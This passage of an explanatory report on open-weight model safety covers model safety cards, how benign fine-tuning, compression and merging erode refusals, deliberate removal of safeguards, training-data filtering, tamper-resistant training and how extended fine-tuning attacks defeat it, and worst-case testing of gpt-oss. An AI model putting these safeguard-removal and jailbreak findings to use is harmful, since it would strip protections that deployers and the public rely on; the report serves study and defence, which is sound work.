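Other researchers have tried to measure how many cards contain safety information, with widely differing results. The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), searched the 32,111 cards in an October 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face for standard sections, such as one on limitations. Fewer than half of the models had a card at the time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded a sample of 100 cards by how much detail they gave. *A Large-Scale Measurement of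 AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automated tool on 97,940 models to see which facts it could extract. Derivatives have had less attention, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined 1,253 fine-tuned versions and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) of one small Llama model. A keyword filter kept 521 of their cards, and a language model judged whether each documented any safety aims or measures.

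| Study | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% (39.0% in the top 100) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | Top 500 models, January 2026 | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | A safety-risk assessment the tool could extract | 9.8% |
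| *Safety Direction Adapter* | 1,253 derivatives of one model | Safety aims or measures | 4.8% |

The high figures come from studies that used small or very popular samples and counted even a bare mention of safety. Mamirov and colleagues say that the safety evaluations they found were often superficial. The low figures are undercounts. Erfan and colleagues' tool found a statement of intended use for none of the 97,940 models, although many cards plainly have one, so it must miss a lot. It also found a description for nearly every model, but only 0.22% of those descriptions were more than placeholder text.

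No single percentage is trustworthy, but a few patterns hold up. Detailed safety information is much rarer than a mention of safety, and it tends to accompany other good documentation. In Erfan and colleagues' data, the tool found a risk assessment for 29% of models that had a licence, a named dataset and a linked paper, and for 1.3% of models with none of these. Derivatives seem to be documented worse than the models they come from, although the evidence covers only one family. This matters to the hotel chain if it downloads someone's fine-tuned version of Llama, because Meta's long card doesn't describe that version.

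Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage. A deployer comparing three models may have to read all three cards in full.

### Warnings without tests, and influence nobody mentions

Chae and colleagues describe two gaps that matter most to anyone building on a model. They give no count for either, but other studies suggest that both are common.

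A model card may warn that the model "may generate harmful content" without giving the prompts the publisher tried, the failures it saw or the conditions that made them more frequent. That warning applies to every language model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them or decide where to put a filter. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections among the top 100 cards, so they were common even for the better-documented models.

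Model cards can also omit the influence of other models. A publisher can use an existing model to write training examples, train a new model to imitate its answers (distillation), or have it judge which of two answers is better. These methods don't copy weights, but they can transfer behaviour, including what the new model refuses and how it discusses contested subjects. If the card doesn't mention this influence, a deployer can't tell whether the publisher chose the model's safety behaviour or it came from another company's model. The deployer could also choose two models from different publishers so that one can check the other, without knowing that both learned from the same source and may miss the same problems.

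### A safety card for an invented model

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to close these gaps. The example below uses the parts they propose, with invented names and figures. In it, a software firm fine-tunes an open-weight model called Larch 8B on hotel enquiries and publishes the result as Larch Concierge.

| Part | What it asks for | Entry for Larch Concierge |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Scope | What the card covers | Safety of this version at release; no guarantee of safe use |
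| 1. Identity and deployment | Version, type, tools, size, training compute, intended and discouraged uses, assumptions about deployment | Version 1.0; chat model with 8 billion parameters and no tools; under 10^25 operations in training; for guests' questions, not medical or legal advice; nobody monitors its use |
| 2. Heritage | Base model, merging, influence from other models, synthetic data, data rights | Based on Larch 8B; no merging; a closed commercial model wrote 60% of the training conversations and may have shaped tone and refusals; data licences partly documented |
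| 3. Alignment | Each stage of safety training, who or what gave feedback, attacks by testers | Fine-tuned on human and synthetic examples; no further safety training; four employees attacked it before release, no outsiders |
| 4. Observed behaviour | Results after changes, on harmful requests, sensitive subjects, jailbreaks, bias and removal of safeguards; advice to users | Refused 88% of 200 direct harmful requests (Larch 8B: 96%) and 71% when framed as fiction; long conversations and bias not tested; add a filter on incoming messages |
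| 5. Benchmarks (optional) | Scores on public safety tests | None |
| 6. Limits and gaps | Known failures, matters not tested | Sometimes invents refund terms; tested in English only |
| 7. Derivatives | Notice to anyone who changes the model | Results apply to version 1.0 only; test again and replace this card after any change |
| 8. Related documents | Use policy, licence, technical report, whether they agree, contact, next review | All linked and consistent; safety contact listed; next review in June 2027 |

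The hotel chain would learn from this not to rely on the base model's card, because Larch Concierge failed on 24 of the 200 direct requests and its base model failed on 8, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It would also know to run its own tests in its guests' other languages.

The form has weaknesses, though. Many fields in part 4 are tick boxes, such as one for resisting attempts to override instructions. Another has the options "resistant", "vulnerable" or "not tested" for keeping the system message secret. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model kept its message secret 83% of the time, and a publisher could defend calling that either "resistant" or "vulnerable". A tick without a rate repeats the problem the card is meant to solve. Part 4 also has a field for the most effective way of bypassing the safeguards, which would help attackers if a publisher answered in full. A failure rate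 and a broad category, as in OpenAI's card, would be enough. The form has only a single blank space for advice on what to add around the model, which is what a deployer needs most.

### Cost, self-reporting and safety for show

Chae and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that mandatory disclosure has a poor record. Critics of nutrition labels and privacy notices argue that these cost a lot to produce, crowd out more useful information and rarely help the people they are for. Chae and colleagues reply that those labels and notices were aimed at consumers, whereas model cards go to technically capable readers, and that weak voluntary disclosure may invite stricter regulation. They also accept that a card shouldn't overwhelm readers with detail.

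The point about capable readers is only partly convincing. Judging by the Menlo survey, many companies may have nobody who can interpret a jailbreak rate. Writing a card takes little time. A Hugging Face employee who wrote new cards for Liang and colleagues took about 40 minutes each, though that would leave no time for safety tests. Most of the work for the proposed card would be in parts 3 to 5, because they report work that the publisher must do first.

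A more serious objection is that publishers are describing their own products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded reports on bias, sensitive content, privacy and four other subjects from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Publishers' own reports, on open and closed models, averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the team searched for outside studies by subject and so mostly found ones with something to report. But ten interviews with developers support this finding. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

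Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure is harder when a model's card, use policy and licence must agree. Requiring agreement would catch contradictions, but the same publisher writes all three documents and can leave the same fact out of each. Their other proposals, which are independent audits, checks by the hosting platform and tests by the user community, are better. Reuel and colleagues also propose legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

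Outsiders can't check everything, however. Anyone with the weights can repeat the tests in part 4 of the safety card, but parts 2 and 3 depend on training records that only the publisher has. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show with little computation whether two models share an ancestor, but methods for tracing merged models and distillation are much less developed. This makes the influence that Chae and colleagues most want publishers to disclose the hardest to verify.

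The last objection is that companies will fill in forms to look responsible without making anything safer, a practice known as safetywashing. Chae and colleagues answer that disclosure should focus on real safety outcomes instead of lists of metrics, and say they designed the card accordingly. The card asks for observed failures and untested areas, which helps readers spot empty answers, but its tick boxes also make it easier for companies to give them.

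### Do better cards change what deployers do?

No study seems to have shown that detailed model cards lead people to add safeguards. The closest thing to an experiment is by Liang and colleagues, who added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, they rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The extra downloads in the first batch may have come from people who wanted the code examples, and Liang and colleagues didn't track what users built or whether they added a filter.

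Two other studies looked at how people read and write model cards. In the study for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), analysts thought aloud while exploring a standard card and an interactive one. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested ways to nudge authors into writing fuller cards, and scored the results by whether information was present, not whether it was correct. Neither study measured how people deployed a model afterwards.

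Chae and colleagues leave the question to future work and suggest controlled experiments on developers' behaviour. Researchers could give some teams a card with failure rates and others a card with a general warning, ask all the teams to build the same hotel assistant, and compare the guardrails they add and how well their assistants withstand attack.

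## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody trains it to do harm. Larch Concierge, the invented hotel model, refused 88% of direct harmful requests, while its base model refused 96%. Real models often lose refusals in the same way, and the loss ranges from almost none to far more than eight percentage points. A company has to test its own model's safety after fine-tuning, because a model that has become less safe can still do better on every test of its actual job.

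### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. A hotel, for example, might use examples in which guests ask about parking or breakfast and get helpful replies. If none of the examples contains a refusal, the training does nothing to preserve the model's refusals and may change weights they depend on.

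Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety training. The model may forget its safety training as it learns the new task, or training on many helpful answers may make it more likely to comply with any request. There is also evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that has begun with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, so fine-tuning that changes how answers begin can also remove the refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this effect on opening words among several explanations. Another is that fine-tuning can push a model out of a "safe basin", a region of weight settings in which it remains safe.

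Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. For each original model, they built a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. The classifier worked as well as before at the end of the user's request in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% for the other versions.

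It therefore seems unlikely that the model has simply forgotten which requests are harmful. It still contains that information, but the information leads to a refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and notes that the damage sometimes levels off after as few as 100 training examples. Cao and colleagues claim only that the shift they measured occurs alongside the lost refusals, not that it causes them. Their classifier was also less accurate on requests from sources it had not seen.

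### The 2023 experiments

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

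| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

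The harmful examples did the most damage, but the last three rows matter more to an ordinary company. Those datasets are public collections of useful questions and answers, and one pass through them was enough to weaken the model's safety training. The damage was consistently greater on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects.

### Newer models and different kinds of data

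Cao and colleagues repeated the harmless part of this experiment on eight newer chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most of their runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, in this case on 1,600 examples. They counted refusals as weakened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions, each of which complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful test requests than the original model did.

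Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended largely on the type of data. Refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on general or coding instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It started to give a plan after training on 1,600 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with.

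| Model | Original | LoRA, mathematics or medical exams | LoRA, instructions | All weights trained, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13.2–21.9% | Not tested |

The three exceptions were all versions of one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points after mathematics training. Repeating a run with the same model and data but a different random starting point also changed the compliance rate, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company therefore can't assume that a safety result still applies after it fine-tunes again.

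Cao and colleagues didn't test customer service data, but a hotel's past conversations with guests are probably more like general instructions than exam questions, because the answers are open-ended and nearly always helpful. Cao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models and make no claims about models that reason before answering.

However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset that left this model's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' runs. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the conflicting results, so a harmless-looking dataset does not guarantee that a model will remain safe after fine-tuning.

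Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) had more reassuring results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Task accuracy nearly always rose. Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, a 4-billion-parameter model became safer, and only the smallest became less safe on average.

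They also found that some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions carried the format over to harmful requests, answering them with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A sudden rise in an automated harm score can therefore mean that the model is giving meaningless answers, so someone should read a sample before drawing conclusions.

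An easy test can make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a public medical version of Llama-2-7b-chat. The model refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 31% of the time.

### Compression and merging

Compressing a model can change what it refuses, even without any training. Many deployers run compressed copies, which store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space.

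Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 builds of six small models, mostly compressed copies. In nine builds, the text quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose. Formats that kept five or more bits per weight changed refusals by less than 3 points.

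Compressing a model to 4 bits can raise or lower how often it complies with harmful requests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% in a 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. In a stress test that made refusing harder, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. A popular 4-bit format from another tool did not shift the results for either Llama or Qwen2.5. Kaya traced the shifts to the particular rounding errors in each copy, since random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. Deployers therefore have to test the exact file they will run, because a good result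 for "the 4-bit version" may refer to a different file.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and its effect on safety depends on which models are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with their pre-trained versions. Scores on a test of toxic language worsened to near the level of the pre-trained model, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merged a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. This often preserved safety and improved task results, but some categories of harm did not benefit, and the best merging method differed between models. "Merging with the base model" can mean either procedure, so a company should check which one a tool performs.

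### How much the refusals were holding back

When someone deliberately removes a model's refusals, the danger depends on what the model could already do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates this danger by multiplying the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after the safeguards are removed.

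They applied the measure to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the safety training had suppressed answers without removing knowledge. Accuracy increased with model size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest.

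If both of those models went from 5% compliance to 95%, the smaller one's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95), and the larger one's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe with their refusals in place, but the larger model scores much higher without them. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen 2.5 too.

The trend is more informative than the absolute scores. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with requests could score 0.24. Answering exam-style questions is also easier than giving someone working instructions, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge when they call the product a proxy. They also studied models with ordinary safety training, not safeguards designed to survive modification. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so such designs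 can at most make safeguards harder to remove.

Models with deliberately weakened refusals, usually called "uncensored", are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 such models and found that they complied with substantially more unsafe requests than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% on average. Deployers looking for a compressed copy of a well-known model could download an uncensored one by mistake, so they should check which model the copy was made from.

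### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

The simplest precaution is to add safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more than 500 didn't lower the rate further, and even the lowest rate was well above the original model's 5.5%. They didn't measure how the safety examples affected task performance.

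*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) found that a more elaborate version did better in tests. This method stores harmful prompts along with the safety-trained model's raw scores for each possible next word, then penalises the new model during fine-tuning for drifting from those scores. Of the six methods the paper adapted, it gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, and it preserved task performance across three tasks and three model families. It requires custom training code, extra computation at each step and a good set of safety prompts. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and were already old when the study appeared.

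A company can also limit how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more. Cao and colleagues' figures for Llama and Qwen show that training only a LoRA add-on weakens safety less than training every weight, but a model trained this way can still answer a third of harmful requests, which is too many to consider it safe. Alssum and colleagues tested a penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Any of these limits can stop the model from learning its new task properly, so the company has to tune the strength of the penalty.

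Stopping fine-tuning early does not reliably limit the damage. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the early stages were the worst time to stop.

A company that fine-tunes with its own short system message could restore the publisher's recommended one before launch. This adds only a little text to each request, but there is less evidence that it helps. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5% with different system messages, so the wording may have some effect. But they trained and tested each model with the same message, so their tests didn't measure whether restoring the original would bring refusals back. A company can find out by running its safety tests with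 both messages.

If fine-tuning has already damaged a model's safety training, the original model can help repair it. One option is to merge the two models. Chhabra and colleagues developed another, which copies the original model's internal signal for refusal into the fine-tuned weights without further training. With an early version of this method, the automated attack's success rate on the medical model fell from 31% to 4%, but the success rate on one of the other adversarial tests rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. A repaired model therefore needs the full set of tests again.

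None of these measures is dependable enough to justify skipping a comparison with the original model on the same prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can meet a limit on average safety loss while getting much worse on a small group of prompts, which is a good reason to compare results by subject. Results on single prompts are less informative. Kaya found that even mild 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of stress-test prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. The comparison requires a second set of model runs and some staff time to read the answers where the two models differ.

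### A better assistant that refuses less

Suppose the hotel chain fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 past conversations with guests, then repeats the fine-tuning with 500 safety examples added. The results below are invented, but the loss of refusals is within the range Cao and colleagues measured for this model after training on instructions.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with safety examples |
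|---|---|---|---|
| Guests' questions answered correctly (of 500) | 360 | 440 | 435 |
| Harmful requests refused (of 300) | 297 | 189 | 240 |
| Of these, requests about fraud refused (of 100) | 99 | 41 | 72 |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered (of 100) | 92 | 97 | 90 |

Fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy on guests' questions from 72% to 88%, but it also raises the number of harmful requests the model answers from 3 to 111 out of 300. More than half of those 111 requests are about fraud. A team that tested only accuracy would miss the second change, launch the fine-tuned model and report a success.

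The safety examples restore about half of the lost refusals, much like Qi and colleagues' best result with Alpaca, but the model gives guests five fewer correct answers and refuses a few more harmless requests. It also still answers 60 harmful requests, and the chain has to decide whether the extra accuracy from fine-tuning is worth that. If most of the accuracy gain comes from learning the hotel's rules, the chain could keep the original model and supply those rules with each question.

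## What should a publisher do before releasing the weights?

Refusal training comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning can undo it. A publisher that wants protection to last after release has to start earlier, with the training data. It then has to find out what a determined person could modify the finished model to do, and decide whether to release the weights, knowing that it can't recall them afterward.

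### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's training data keeps the model from knowing about it. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full training data and others on data without biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

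A keyword search flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words. The rest, about 92%, went straight into the training data. The strict filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

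The study tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. It did not test whether anyone could build a weapon with the models. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of such questions right, against 25% for guessing, so the study dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no noticeable loss.

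The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the subject when fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which researchers had added after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, so a hotel chain that trains a filtered model on guests' questions is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

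Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. The research datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless material.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. A model connected to a search engine could therefore retrieve information that filtering had removed from its training data, although a person with that search engine could also read the papers directly. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to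 scramble its internal processing of harmful text, reduced the problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

Filtering training data works for harms that depend on precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but it has not reliably stopped models from writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour requires no rare facts. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

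The filters removed many harmless documents, and standard tests may not reveal everything the models lost as a result. The models were also small, had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than popular models of their size. A publisher of a much larger model can't assume it would get the same result.

When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such cut. It found no substantial difference in biology, so halving the material on a subject evidently still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

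Readers can tell little about how safe a model is from a publisher's statement that it "filtered the training data". O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method or with what success. A publisher should disclose all four, and can do so without releasing the removed text.

### Training a model to resist tampering

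A publisher can also try to make the finished model hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge. The training program then runs a short simulated attack on the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would work less well. It repeats this hundreds of times. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that minimise

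> a × (average success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The measure of attack success turned out to be important. When the team simply rewarded the model for raising the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. They got better results by rewarding it for staying as uncertain as possible about dangerous text throughout the attack.

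They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects, where a lower score is safer and guessing gets 25%, and on other subjects, where a higher score is better.

| Subject | Hazardous questions: no safeguard | Hazardous questions: best rival method, after attacks | Hazardous questions: TAR, after attacks | Other subjects: before and after adding TAR |
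|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR's protection was much stronger than that of earlier methods, but it reduced accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few deployers would accept that loss if they could choose an unprotected model instead. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the standard Llama model.

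Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods. It repeated the attacks on TAR and one other method with different random starting points and small changes to the set-up. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), this was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests.

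Zloczower and colleagues then asked what happens when the attacker continues the attack. They surveyed fifteen defences, which broadly try either to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour or to make it useless if it does. All fifteen rely on assumptions about the attack, such as its length, that an attacker doesn't have to follow once the weights are public.

Six of the defences were tested on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.372. In the most aggressive runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

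Some defences partly worked. One kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout, but that model answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly at the start, against 66.4% without the defence. In several other runs, the attack damaged the model's general ability, which also made it less useful to an attacker. The study did not test TAR, and it ran each attack only once. Even so, tamper-resistant training in 2026 looks like a way to delay an attacker. A publisher can include it if the loss of ability is small, but should decide whether to release the weights on the assumption that someone will eventually remove the protection.

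### Testing the worst version others could make

That decision requires knowing what the model can do without its safeguards. Researchers and publishers often test only the original model. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that this can make the safeguards look better than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at public documents in mid-2025 and found no sign that leading publishers of open-weight models rigorously tested what happens after someone removes the safeguards. OpenAI published such a test the following month.

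Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b not to refuse requests, and made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

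Under a fixed limit in its internal rules, OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level.

The model's refusals were easy to remove, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. A publisher that tested only the released version would have recorded the zero without learning that the model could answer the questions.

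The altered model did less well on other tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower than o3 on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3 on cybersecurity.

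Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make was no more capable overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's limit. They also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. They judged that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI cites the study as one of its reasons for going ahead.

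The study has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their specialist training data was limited, they gave the model only basic tools, and most of the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so real attackers might get more out of the model. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, but this errs on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. A company that has paid to train a model has an interest in finding it safe to release, so the outside tests by SecureBio are a useful check.

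The result also estimates only the worst version of gpt-oss that anyone could make in August 2025. The weights will stay the same, but fine-tuning methods and the tools people connect to models keep improving, so someone may be able to make a worse version two years later.

### When small increases add up

The comparison with existing open-weight models tests marginal risk, the danger a release adds given what people can already obtain. There is a good case for using this test, because if a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and honest users lose out.

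But a rule based only on marginal risk can permit a large increase in small steps. Suppose experts score how much help a model could give an attacker, a score of 100 is unacceptable, and the highest-scoring open-weight model is at 60. Every publisher agrees to release only models that score at most 3 points above the highest already available. Because each release can raise the limit for the next, the fourteenth could score 102 without any publisher breaking the rule.

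Wallace and colleagues raise this danger and urge publishers to consider absolute risk as well. The objection doesn't defeat their own argument, because it also relied on a fixed limit. If the altered gpt-oss had reached the "High" level, the existence of similar models would have been a poor reason to release it. A later publisher that uses gpt-oss as its baseline without also comparing its model with a fixed limit is relying on only the weaker part of the argument.

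A fixed limit works only if publishers agree on it, and they do not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The least cautious publisher can therefore set the baseline for everyone else.

In the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, Tse and colleagues likewise warn that individually acceptable releases can together create a substantial risk, and they ask publishers to review the trend periodically. But they also recommend testing models more intensively the closer they come to the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well below. This has the same flaw as a marginal test, because closed models keep improving. A model well below this year's best may be more dangerous than anything available two years ago, so the lighter checks should still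 include a fixed limit.

### Releasing in stages

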